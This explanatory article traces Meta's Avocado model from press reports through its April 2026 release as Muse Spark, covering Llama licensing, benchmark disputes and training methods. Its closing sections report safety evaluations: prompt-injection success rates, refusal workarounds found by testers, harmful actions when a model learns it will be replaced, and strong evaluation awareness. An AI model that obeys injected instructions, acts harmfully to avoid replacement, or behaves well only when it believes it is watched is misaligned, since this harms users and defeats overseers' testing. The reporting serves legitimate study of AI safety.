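# Meta's Avocado model: from reported codename to Muse Spark and its open-weight version

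## Meta's open-weight Llama models and the new team after Llama 4

Avocado was the internal codename of the first large language model from Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the artificial intelligence division that Meta formed in mid-2025. A large language model is a program that learns from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions, write and code. Meta released Avocado on 8 April 2026 under the name Muse Spark. Meta's earlier language models, the Llama series, had been free for anyone to download, but press reports in December 2025 suggested that Avocado might break with that practice. At first, Muse Spark ran only on Meta's servers. On 15 October 2026, Meta published a later version, Muse Spark Open, for download.

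### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and most general stage, the model learns from an enormous dataset and becomes what developers call a base model. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model reasons and behaves and which requests it refuses. Many developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. The weights contain the results of all this training, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's help.

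The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Other people use the model through the developer's products or an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can monitor for misuse, fix a fault for every user at once, charge for access and switch the model off.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests how valuable a published model can be to a university or small firm. These users can run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there. They can also fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on specialised material, to draft legal documents or handle a language that large companies neglect. But malicious users can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and people who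 study an open model closely may find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

Publication is also irreversible. A company that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but once it has published a model, it can only choose differently about the next one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make people install it, and it can't see what people do with their copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests some partial substitutes for this monitoring, such as looking for patterns of abuse on a comparable model's API, or embedding a fingerprint in the weights so that investigators can trace modified copies to their source. It acknowledges that fingerprints are harder to maintain in open-weight models and that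 none of these indirect methods fully makes up for the lost visibility.

### The Llama licence and the meaning of "open source"

Meta usually describes Llama as "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of that term for software, disagrees. It argues that weights alone do not let outsiders reproduce a model or find out where in training a bias crept in. Its AI definition, explained in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, therefore requires developers to publish the weights, the training code and all the training data they can legally share, and to let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. When volunteers tested the definition, a few models met it, including OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Google's T5, but Llama 2 did not. Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen rejected the standard, telling The Verge that "there is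 no single open source AI definition", according to OODA Loop.

Part of this dispute concerns the licence terms rather than definitions. Meta published its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and the Open Source Initiative objected that the model's terms ruled out commercial reuse, according to Young's *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI* (2026). Llama 2, released in July 2023, came with terms for businesses, but Fortune (2023) reported that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence. That limit has stayed in the licence since, including in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

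Under the Llama 4 terms, licensees below the limit pay nothing. They may copy, modify and redistribute the model, and they own their modifications. They must display "Built with Llama" on their product or its documentation and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". The Llama 2 terms were stricter and prohibited using the model to improve any other language model.

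A company with more than 700 million users has no rights under the licence unless Meta grants them "in its sole discretion". The threshold applies to user numbers in the calendar month before the model's release, so a start-up that passes it later keeps its rights to that version. In practice the clause can only affect a handful of very large companies, the ones best placed to compete with Meta for users.

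Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. Both models Meta released were multimodal. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on them. The Open Source Initiative had already criticised a similar exclusion in the Llama 3 terms, and in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* it accused Meta of "open washing".

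Meta can end the licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. If the user keeps it, Meta can sue but cannot delete the file from the user's computer.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness in 2024

*Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay by Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company gave its models away. Meta published it on its website on 23 July 2024, together with the Llama 3.1 models. Fortune (2024) judged that the Llama 3 generation had mostly caught up with closed rivals in speed and accuracy.

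Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that outgrew the closed versions of Unix sold by technology companies. He argued that developers want models they can adapt, run cheaply and keep using regardless of what a supplier decides. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI, after it had spent years building phone apps on Apple's terms. If outsiders adopted Llama and built tools around it, Meta would benefit from their work.

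All of this would apply to OpenAI or Google too, but they kept their best models closed. Zuckerberg argued that Meta was different because selling access to AI models was not its business. A company that charges for an API loses customers if it publishes the weights, because anyone with enough computers can then offer the same model for less. Meta made its money from advertising, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue or its ability to pay for research.

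The essay's argument depends mostly on this premise, which describes how Meta made money in 2024 rather than a principle about openness. If Meta began to sell access to its models, or came to need the revenue, the same reasoning would favour keeping them closed.

Zuckerberg added that AI was so competitive that releasing any single model would give away little. The Next Web's *What we can learn from Avocado* (2026) takes the opposite view, pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, along with smaller distilled versions, some of them built on Llama. The Next Web considers this a significant disadvantage for Meta. The example is weaker than it looks because Llama was the base for only some of the small versions, not for R1 itself, the model that made DeepSeek a serious rival.

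### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two new models for download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. All three used a mixture-of-experts design, which was new for Llama. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. Its total parameters, meaning all of its weights, must fit in memory, but the computation for each token involves only the active ones. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives these sizes:

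| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Available for download |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Available for download |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | Still in training |

Meta used Behemoth as a teacher model, distilling Maverick from it during pretraining. According to Meta, Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. Meta also advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

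Critics widely panned Llama 4 "as a dud", according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. The Next Web instead calls the early reception mixed, and says some developers found that the models did worse than their competitors.

People conflated two accusations about the benchmark results, though the evidence for them differs a great deal. One came from an anonymous post, which Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduces. The writer claimed to have resigned from Meta after managers suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training. This would have been cheating, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable. The accusation rests on that post and the rumours around it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, said the claims were "simply not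 true", as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported.

The other accusation was correct. Meta had earned Maverick's 1417 score on LMArena with a version it had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Its announcement mentioned "an experimental chat version", and the entry on the site had "Experimental" in its name. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that nothing on the site told visitors the result did not apply to the freely available model. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with many variants and that this one "also performs well on LM Arena", according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

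Meta had not broken LMArena's rules. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* recounts that LMArena still criticised the company for not making the customisation clear, and tightened its policies. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that when LMArena tested the unmodified Maverick, it ranked below rivals that were already months old. This was especially awkward for an open-weight release, because the appeal of such a model is that people can run the version that earned the score.

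Behemoth might have repaired the damage, but Meta postponed it repeatedly and never published its weights. In the results Meta previewed, Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* adds that it trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and Meta had none until Muse Spark a year later.

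### The new team and the 2025 letter

Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leadership. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI systems. It also hired Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer, to lead the new MSL. According to Kahn, Wang and Zuckerberg offered researchers at rival laboratories packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Inside MSL, Meta set up TBD Lab, a small group under Wang, to train its next large models, and this group built Avocado.

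The new leaders soon questioned the open-weight policy. In July 2025 the New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* reproduces the opening of the report. According to the newspaper's sources, Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of disappointing internal results, and testing stopped once the new lab started work. Some outlets presented the discussions as a decision. Analytics India Magazine, for example, wrote that Meta "reportedly plans to abandon" the model. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, noted however that Zuckerberg would still have to approve any change.

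On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on Meta's website. He wrote that developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, was "now in sight". He said Meta wanted to give everyone a superintelligence of their own, while some other companies wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. He thought the benefits should be shared with the world as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

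In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that open models were safer because more people could inspect them and find their faults. In the letter, he gave safety as the reason for holding some models back. He gave no test for deciding which ones, and he did not mention revenue, which had been central to his 2024 argument. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took the wording as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. TechCrunch read it in much the same way in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

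After the New York Times report, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source AI was "unchanged", and Meta gave the same answer after the letter. It said it planned to "continue releasing leading open source models" and had never released everything it developed. That was accurate, but it committed Meta to very little. The company could keep its strongest model closed and still fulfill that promise by releasing a weaker one that led the open-weight field.

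## What was reported about Avocado, December 2025 to March 2026

Before April 2026, most of what the public knew about Avocado came from unnamed people who spoke to reporters about Meta's internal plans. Meta answered some of these stories with short statements, and two of its executives made general remarks about the new lab's models.

### The December reports

CNBC reported on 9 December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Avocado was running late. Many at Meta had expected the model before the end of the year, but the company was now aiming for the first quarter of 2026. According to eWeek's *From ‘Llama’ to ‘Avocado’* (2025), CNBC's sources said the model was still going through training-related performance tests and could be proprietary.

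A Meta spokesperson told CNBC that training was "going according to plan" and that there had been "no meaningful timing changes". This does not strictly contradict the report, since employees may have expected a date that Meta had never set as its target. The statement did not cover the model's weights, and neither eWeek nor Keegan, in *Falling behind its rivals and facing internal tension*, records any answer from Meta on whether Avocado would be closed.

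Bloomberg published its own story the next day, which the Los Angeles Times later reprinted. Wagner and Griffin (2025) wrote in *Inside Meta’s gamble on monetizable AI tech* that Zuckerberg was involved in the project day to day and was turning the company towards a model it could make money from. Their sources, who would not speak publicly about internal plans, expected Avocado in the spring and said Meta might keep it closed and sell access.

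On 18 December, Wang told Meta employees that Avocado would focus on better coding, according to *Meta Reported to Develop New AI Image and Video Model Mango* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025). He was speaking in an internal question-and-answer session with Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, which the Wall Street Journal reported the same day. Meta was developing Avocado alongside Mango, a model for images and video. The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026* gives the planned release as the first half of 2026, a looser target than CNBC's.

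CNBC and Bloomberg reported that Meta might release Avocado as a closed model, not that it had decided to. Bloomberg wrote that the model "may be launched as a 'closed' model", and the same wording appears in Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025). Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* pointed out that both outlets described only a possibility, and Quartz also presented it as one.

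Many other outlets were less cautious about whether Avocado would be closed. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* said, based on the Bloomberg story, that the model "is expected to launch as a closed model". CNBC had written only that the model "could" be proprietary, but Chang and Hsiao's *Meta reportedly delays Llama successor, shifts to closed-source AI amid internal reorganization* described a strategic shift already under way. Chang and Hsiao also wrote that Zuckerberg had reportedly confirmed Meta would not open-source models capable of superintelligence, although his July letter had only promised care in choosing what to release. By 2 April 2026, The Next Web was writing that Avocado "would be proprietary", while acknowledging that Meta had made no official statement about the model.

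These retellings also tended to treat a closed Avocado as the end of Meta's open releases, although Meta had told the New York Times in July 2025 that it expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models". Siegler quotes Meta's full reply in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*.

### Distillation from Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen

Citing Bloomberg's sources, Wagner and Griffin also reported that in training Avocado, TBD Lab was distilling from several other companies' models, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. All three are open-weight, so Meta could collect as many of their answers as it wanted without using a competitor's API.

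Gao and Chen, in *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, mistakenly called the OpenAI model one of the company's "proprietary systems". If it had been proprietary, Meta would have had to get the training material through a service that OpenAI controls. Gao and Chen also noted that it was unclear which Qwen model Meta had used. Distillation can involve using a few thousand of another model's answers to teach one narrow skill, or millions to shape a model's general behaviour, so the term alone doesn't show how much the other models contributed to Avocado.

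The use of Qwen was awkward for Zuckerberg. In January 2025 he had worried on Joe Rogan's podcast that state censorship might shape Chinese models (Chelsea_Sun, 2025, *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen*). The concern applies to distillation too, because a model can learn its teacher's evasive answers along with its skills. How much it applies depends on the training material, since solutions to mathematics problems carry far less political content than answers about Chinese history.

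It was also a reversal of roles, since Chinese companies had earlier built on Llama. Gao and Chen give the example of the start-up 01.AI, which drew criticism in 2023 and 2024 for not fully disclosing its use of Llama.

### The reported reasons for closing the model

Bloomberg emphasised revenue. Meta had pledged to spend $600 billion on infrastructure in the United States over three years, and investors wanted to know when its AI spending would pay off. Charging for Avocado would contradict the premise of Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

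But Meta may not have needed to sell access. In March, PYMNTS's *Meta's Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny* pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent their computing power to cloud customers, while Meta has no such business. PYMNTS expected Meta to earn money from AI mainly by improving its advertising, recommendations and assistants. Publishing a model's weights does little damage to that income, as Zuckerberg had argued. Revenue is therefore a good reason for closing Avocado only if Meta meant to charge outsiders for it, and by then it had offered developers only a limited preview of an API for Llama.

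Llama 4's poor reception explains why Zuckerberg replaced the team better than it explains why Meta would close the next model, since withholding the weights does not improve a model. The reception did reduce what Meta could hope to gain from openness, because outsiders will only build tools around a model they want to use. According to Bloomberg's report, as relayed by Chelsea_Sun, some employees were told after the launch to stop talking publicly about open source and Llama while Meta's leaders reconsidered both, and some were also encouraged to keep Yann LeCun out of the spotlight. LeCun, who led Meta's long-term AI research for years and had recently left, is a prominent supporter of open source.

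The new leaders' own preference has the most reporting behind it. Bloomberg's sources called Wang an advocate of closed models, CNBC reported that Wang and other new leaders had questioned the open-source strategy, and the New York Times had described similar discussions in July. All three relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may have been trying to influence the decision. In July, Siegler suggested that people inside Meta might be leaking the debate to pressure the company to stay open.

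CNBC also reported that some Meta employees were angry that DeepSeek's R1 model had used pieces of Llama's architecture, meaning the network's design rather than its learned weights. Accounts of what DeepSeek took differ. The New York Times passage that Siegler quotes refers to Meta's "open source code", while Siegler suggests that DeepSeek may have distilled Llama, meaning it trained its own model on Llama's answers. The clearest connection is the small Llama-based models released alongside R1, but DeepSeek made those by training Llama on R1's answers, the reverse of what Siegler suggests.

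Keeping Avocado closed would at least address the complaint about architecture, because anyone who has a model's weights can see how its network is laid out. But the complaint is hard to reconcile with the distillation report. If both accounts are accurate, Meta employees resented a competitor for building on Llama while their colleagues used three competitors' open models to help build Avocado. The employees who complained may not have chosen the training data, and a company can profit from others' open models while publishing none of its own. Still, the complaint is hard to defend on principle, and Meta's own Llama 4 licence allowed other developers to improve their models with Llama's outputs if they followed its naming rule.

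eWeek added security concerns to the list, but the only support it offered was Zuckerberg's July letter. The people who talked to CNBC and Bloomberg in December mostly described commercial motives and internal disagreements.

### Davos and the pretraining memo

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was the first executive to speak on the record about what the new lab had produced. At a press briefing in Davos on 21 January 2026, he said that MSL had delivered its first important models internally that month and called them "very good". Dastin (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*, reported for Reuters that the lab was "basically six months into the work, not quite even". Bosworth did not name the models, so it is unclear from his remarks whether Avocado was one of them. He said the technology was unfinished and that a "tremendous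 amount of work" remained in post-training before a model was ready for employees or consumers.

Two weeks later The Information published details of an internal memo by Megan Fu, a product manager at MSL. Times of AI's *Meta’s Avocado AI Model Reportedly Outperforming Rivals Even Before Launch* dates the memo to 20 January, the day before Bosworth spoke. Fu wrote that Meta had finished pretraining Avocado and that it was the company's most capable base model so far. According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, she made three main comparisons:

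- Avocado outperformed the best freely available base models.
- In knowledge, visual perception and multilingual tasks, it could compete with leading models that had already been through post-training.
- It used computing power ten times more efficiently than Maverick and a hundred times more efficiently than Behemoth, thanks to better data, better technical foundations and changes in the training method.

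These were a product manager's claims about her own company's model, and the comparisons were favourable to it. Leading closed developers rarely publish their base models, so a comparison with "freely available" models left out much of the strongest competition. Maverick had disappointed developers and Meta had never released Behemoth, so a large improvement over them is less impressive than the multiples suggest. The Decoder's account does not explain how Fu measured efficiency. If the figures meant that Meta could reach the same level of ability with a tenth of the computation, they would still be important, because the company could then train much larger models in the same way.

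Zuckerberg was more modest in public, telling investors on a January call that he expected the first models to be "good" but, above all, to "show the rapid trajectory we're on".

### The March delay and the idea of licensing Gemini

On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado from March to at least May. The story relied on three people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*, and Gruber (2026) quotes its main paragraphs. Avocado had fallen short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in Meta's internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Two of the three people said it had beaten Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, released in March 2025, but not Gemini 3.0, released in November 2025. On these tests, Avocado was therefore between four months and a year behind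 Google.

Reuters cited its own source, a person familiar with the matter, who also placed Avocado between the two Gemini models and expected it in May or June (Rajan, Nair and Paul, 2026, *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports*). This partly corroborates the NYT report, though the same anonymous person may have spoken to both outlets.

The March results don't necessarily conflict with Fu's memo. Fu praised the base model's knowledge, vision and languages, while the March tests covered reasoning, coding and writing, which depend heavily on post-training. heise's *Dissatisfied with performance* also suggests that Meta may have become dissatisfied only after pretraining. The weakness in coding was particularly unwelcome because Wang had told employees in December that Avocado would focus on it.

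A Meta spokesperson repeated Zuckerberg's line from January that the next model would be good and would show the company's "rapid trajectory", and that Meta would "steadily push the frontier" with further releases during the year. Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* quotes a fuller statement, which ends with a promise that people would see the work "very soon". Meta had denied a delay outright in December, but this time, as heise noted, it did not address the postponement.

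The New York Times also reported that the leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for the company's products, without reaching a decision. Oreskovic (2026), in *After spending $14 billion to build an AI super team*, noted that it was unclear from the story whether the leaders had raised the idea with Google or only among themselves. The Information had earlier reported that Meta employees talked to Google Cloud about using Google's models to improve Meta's advertising business.

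Gruber saw little reason for Meta to license a competitor's model if Avocado might be ready in two months, and suspected that Meta was really a year or more away from a competitive model of its own. But Meta may have discussed licensing Gemini as a fallback before it knew how long fixing Avocado would take. Meta released Avocado on 8 April, less than four weeks after the report and earlier than any of the sources had predicted in March.

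TestingCatalog's *Meta tests Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango Agent, and more* reported that Meta was already sending some requests in its Meta AI assistant to Gemini. TestingCatalog had also found an internal menu listing several versions of Avocado, including one with 9 billion parameters and another called "Avocado Thinking 5.6". The menu is reasonable evidence that Meta was still comparing candidates, but much weaker evidence of a licensing deal, because a company can test a competitor's model through an ordinary paid API.

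The last significant report before the release was Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which said on 6 April that Meta planned to eventually offer versions of its new models under an open-source licence. According to its sources, Meta first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and to check that open versions would not add new levels of safety risk. Some of the largest models would stay closed.

The same sources said Wang wanted developers to have an open model made in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's description of Wang as an advocate of closed models, unless he wanted to close only the strongest ones. Axios noted that Alibaba had recently made a similar choice by keeping its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary.

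## Avocado released as the closed model Muse Spark, April 2026

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. The same day, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) identified it as Avocado, in a sentence attributed to Meta, and reported that Wang's team had built it over the previous nine months.

Zuckerberg and Wang later discussed the codenames on Cheeky Pint, John Collison's interview podcast. *Meta弃用“牛油果”“芒果”等AI模型水果代号* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a November 2026 Business Insider story, reports that they confirmed some of the fruit names but does not specify which. Business Insider's source said Meta had stopped naming models after fruit because the names no longer suited its brand. The 凤凰网 account matches Avocado to Muse Spark, Mango to Meta's image and video models, and Watermelon to the later Muse Wonder series. Wang joked that the team had run out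 of fruit, and that only a durian might be bigger than a watermelon.

### The terms of the release

People could use Muse Spark in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, in a quick "Instant" mode or a slower "Thinking" mode. It accepted text, images and speech, and replied in text. Willison (2026) noted in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* that the website required a Facebook or Instagram login. Meta planned to add the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its AI glasses over the following weeks.

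Meta did not publish the weights, and it offered the API only as a private preview for selected partners. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Zuckerberg was firmer on Threads, where he said the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Neither statement gave a date or said how capable the open versions would be.

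The closed release worried the many developers who had built projects on Llama. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Meta's change of course a significant loss for developers. It also interpreted the API preview as preparation to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. When Zuckerberg argued for openness in 2024, he assumed that Meta would not enter that market, although a private preview was still far from a paid service.

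Investors were more pleased, and Meta's shares rose 6.5% that day. But Peers cautioned in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* that the whole market was up strongly.

### How Meta said it had improved training

In a longer technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark*, Meta claimed that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute", meaning less than a tenth as much. Megan Fu had given a similar figure in an internal memo in January. Meta now explained how it had arrived at the number.

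The method depends on a scaling law, a curve that relates the computation spent on training to the performance of the resulting model. A common simplified form is

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the part of the model's prediction error that more training can remove, C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. Meta trained a series of small models with its new methods and fitted a scaling law to their results. It then compared how much computation the old and new methods needed to reach the same level of performance.

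These curves are quite flat, so a modest reduction in error corresponds to a large saving in computation. If α were 0.05 for both methods, for example, cutting the error by about 11% at equal computation would amount to a tenfold saving. Small mistakes in fitting the curve can likewise cause large errors in the estimated saving. A pattern found in small models also may not hold for much larger ones. Like Fu's figure, this one compares Meta with its own earlier work, not with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

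After pretraining, Meta used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good answers. Meta tracked how often a single attempt at a training problem succeeded and how often at least one of 16 attempts did. The second measure matters because reinforcement learning can make a model reliable at one approach while it loses others that would have solved harder problems. Both measures rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps. Meta reported that accuracy also improved smoothly on problems the model had not seen in training, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the gains.

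Meta wanted to serve the model to billions of people, so it also had to limit how long the model reasoned before answering. During reinforcement learning, it rewarded correct answers but subtracted a penalty for thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, this produced three stages. The model first improved by thinking for longer. Then it learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta called "thought compression". Finally, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further. A plausible explanation is that longer thinking initially produced enough extra correct answers to outweigh the penalty. Once the model could solve many of the problems reliably, cutting unnecessary steps became the easier way to raise its reward.

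The third technique was Contemplating mode, which Meta announced with the model but introduced gradually. Several running copies of the model, called agents, reason about a problem in parallel and combine their work. Four agents can finish in little more time than one, whereas a single agent that thinks four times as long takes about four times as long to answer. The total computation still rises, so the method saves time but not money. Meta reported scores of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and 38% on FrontierScience Research. It said these results made Muse Spark competitive with the most intensive reasoning modes of Google's and OpenAI's models.

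### What outsiders could check

Most of the performance figures available in April came from Meta. In Meta's results, Muse Spark was competitive with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on selected benchmarks, but Willison pointed out that it was notably behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding, the intended focus of Avocado, and in long autonomous tasks. Kahn judged that, if independent tests confirmed Meta's results, the model was competitive with its rivals but not ahead of them.

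That condition mattered after the dispute over Maverick's LMArena score, which outsiders could settle because anyone could download Maverick. With Muse Spark, people outside the private preview could only use the chat product, which added Meta's instructions and filters to the model. Meta ran most of its tests on the model without these additions, a version the public could not access. Meta also warned that it might update the product frequently, so someone who repeated a test a month later might be testing a different system.

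Publishing the weights would have solved only some of these problems. Researchers could have repeated the benchmarks on a fixed copy of the model, examined its internal workings and measured how easily fine-tuning removed its refusals. To check the tenfold saving, they would also have needed Meta's training records, or enough detail about the method to repeat the small-model experiments, because they could not determine from the weights how much computation went into training.

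Some outside organisations got access before the release, and their findings were less favourable than Meta's headline scores. A test from the security company Gray Swan measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Attacks on Muse Spark succeeded on the first attempt 6.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5.4, 1.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. An external team of human testers also found a handful of ways around the model's refusals, and Meta fixed most of them in its product before launch.

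### Chemical and biological risk

The most detailed account of the model is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. It is dated 28 April 2026, although Meta's 8 April launch post already referred readers to a report of that name. It follows the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta's updated rules for judging severe risks before release. Under the framework, a model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several specified catastrophic scenarios, such as a small group with limited skills producing a biological weapon.

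Meta concluded that, without safeguards, Muse Spark would probably reach this level for chemical and biological risks. On a test of practical problems in virology laboratories, it scored 49.7%, about the same as GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and up from 26.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta described Muse Spark's performance on such tests as well above that of human experts.

Knowing how to fix a failed experiment has many legitimate uses, so Meta also worked with the British company Faculty to test whether Muse Spark could help an attacker overcome specific obstacles that would otherwise stop them. Meta used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not gone through the usual safety training. It graded the answers against expert-written criteria and compared them with those of three unnamed open-weight models. Muse Spark passed 10 of 15 chemical tasks, while the strongest open-weight model passed 8.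 The open-weight model did slightly better on the 16 biological tasks, scoring 56.3% to Muse Spark's 50.0%, and the two tied at 92.0% on operational tasks such as planning.

These results complicate the case for keeping Muse Spark closed on safety grounds. If a downloadable model can already give an attacker about as much help as Muse Spark, publishing another adds less danger than the "high risk" label suggests. But the tests were small, the experts sometimes disagreed about what would help a real attacker, and the models had no access to tools or the internet. Meta therefore treated the scores as a lower bound.

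Meta judged the risk remaining after safeguards to be "moderate or lower" and released the model. The two key decision-makers on the risk ratings were Meta's director of alignment and risk and Wang, the chief AI officer, whose own lab had built the model.

### Cybersecurity and behaviour as an agent

Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower" even before safeguards, mainly because the model was not very good at hacking. It scored 89.8% on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, close to its competitors' scores of 90.1% to 90.5%, but did much worse at carrying out attacks. It solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in CyBench on the first attempt, while Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set of the same challenges.

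The table gives some of the scores in Meta's report, as of April 2026. A dash means that Meta listed no result.

| Test | Measure (%) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Hacking challenges solved | 65.4 | – | 93.0 | – |
| CyberGym | Success on software vulnerability tasks | 43.5 | – | 66.6 | – |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions taken | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
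| AgentHarm | Harmful multi-step requests carried out | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| AgentDojo | Successful prompt injections | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| MASK | Honest answers under pressure | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| ImpossibleBench | Cheating on impossible tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 11.8 |

Muse Spark did well on the last two tests, which concern honesty and cheating. Its most worrying result was on Agentic Misalignment, which gives a model a job in a fictional company and a reason to misbehave, such as discovering that the company plans to replace it. Muse Spark took harmful actions in nearly half of the cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

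Meta still rated the risk of losing control of the model "moderate or lower", arguing that Muse Spark lacked the abilities to act on such tendencies dangerously. In particular, the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal alongside its assigned task without doing noticeably worse at the task. Meta also said the agentic tests were not yet relevant to Meta AI, which did not let the model take long series of actions through users' other software. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot, but it would not apply if a developer connected the model to email accounts or company databases, as anyone with the weights could do.

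### Apollo Research and evaluation awareness

A good safety score means less if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the release and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it.

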